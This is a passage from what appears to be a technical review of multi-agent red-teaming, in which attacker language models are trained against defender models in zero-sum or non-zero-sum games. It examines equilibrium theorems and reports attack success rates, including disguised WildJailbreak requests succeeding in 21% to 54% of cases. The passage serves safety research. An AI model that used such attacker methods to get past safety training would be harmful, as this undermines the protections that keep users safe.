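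The closest counterpart to exact fictitious play is an earlier paper, *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which kept every attacker and defender its method produced. It used a form of double oracle, training each new model against a mixture of the opponent's stored models. A judge's toxicity score set the zero-sum payoff, with a bonus to the attacker for variety.

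Their games were three-turn conversations between models with 3 billion parameters. Training reduced the success rate of first-turn attacks, which came from a fixed dataset, from 52% to 1%. The trained attacker wrote the prompts in the later turns, where the success rate ended at about 10%. They also found that training on conversations of three to five turns preserved more helpfulness than training on conversations of one or two turns.

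A defender trained against a single opponent can remain vulnerable to others. In another comparison, a defender trained only against a fixed attacker had an average toxicity score of −9.65 against that attacker, where negative scores mean safe answers, but +7.43 against an attacker from the stored collection.

### What the theorems guarantee

Liu and colleagues proved that at a Nash equilibrium the defender gives a safe answer to every prompt, assuming that an unsafe answer earns −1 and a refusal earns at least zero. If the defender answered some prompt unsafely at equilibrium, the attacker could send that prompt every time, so the defender's equilibrium reward could be at most −1. But the defender could get at least zero by refusing everything, so it would gain by deviating, which contradicts the assumption that this was an equilibrium.

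The argument assumes that the defender's answer to each prompt is fixed, but language models normally sample their answers at random. Suppose a defender answers a prompt unsafely 10% of the time, earning -1 for unsafe answers and 1 for the rest. Its average reward is then 0.8, and there is no contradiction if the attacker has other prompts that lower the reward further. Wen and colleagues point out that the theorem guarantees safety only in expectation.

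They obtain a stronger result by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender responds optimally to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Every answer the defender might give is then safe, almost by definition, because an optimal defender will not choose an unsafe answer when refusing has a higher payoff. The proof does not depend on the attacker, so the theorem provides little information about what training against one achieves.

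Paulus and colleagues show that their non-zero-sum game has a unique equilibrium because it penalizes each model for moving away from its starting point. Their derivation lets the defender's strategy depend on the original request and on whether it was harmful. A real defender receives only the rewritten request, so the result applies only if the rewritten request still reveals the intent.

None of these three results proves that training reaches an equilibrium, and "safe" always means that the judge rated the answer safe. Liu and colleagues' measurements suggest that their models were still far from equilibrium. At an equilibrium of the kind their theorem describes, no disguised request should succeed. Their defender gave harmless answers almost 100% of the time to the attacker it trained with, but disguised requests from WildJailbreak succeeded against the five trained models in 21% to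 54% of cases.

Ma and colleagues argue that their method converges because it becomes a form of fictitious play as the bonus for variety shrinks to zero. This form only requires approximately optimal responses, as long as the errors disappear over time. Nobody can check whether the errors disappear for a language model.

Ma and colleagues measured the distance from equilibrium using exploitability, which is another name for the duality gap. It fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 iterations, in units of the judge's toxicity score, which averaged between about −10 and +10 in their test matches. They define equilibrium by comparison with other mixtures of the stored models, so an attacker outside the collection could gain more, and the true gap may be well above 0.8.
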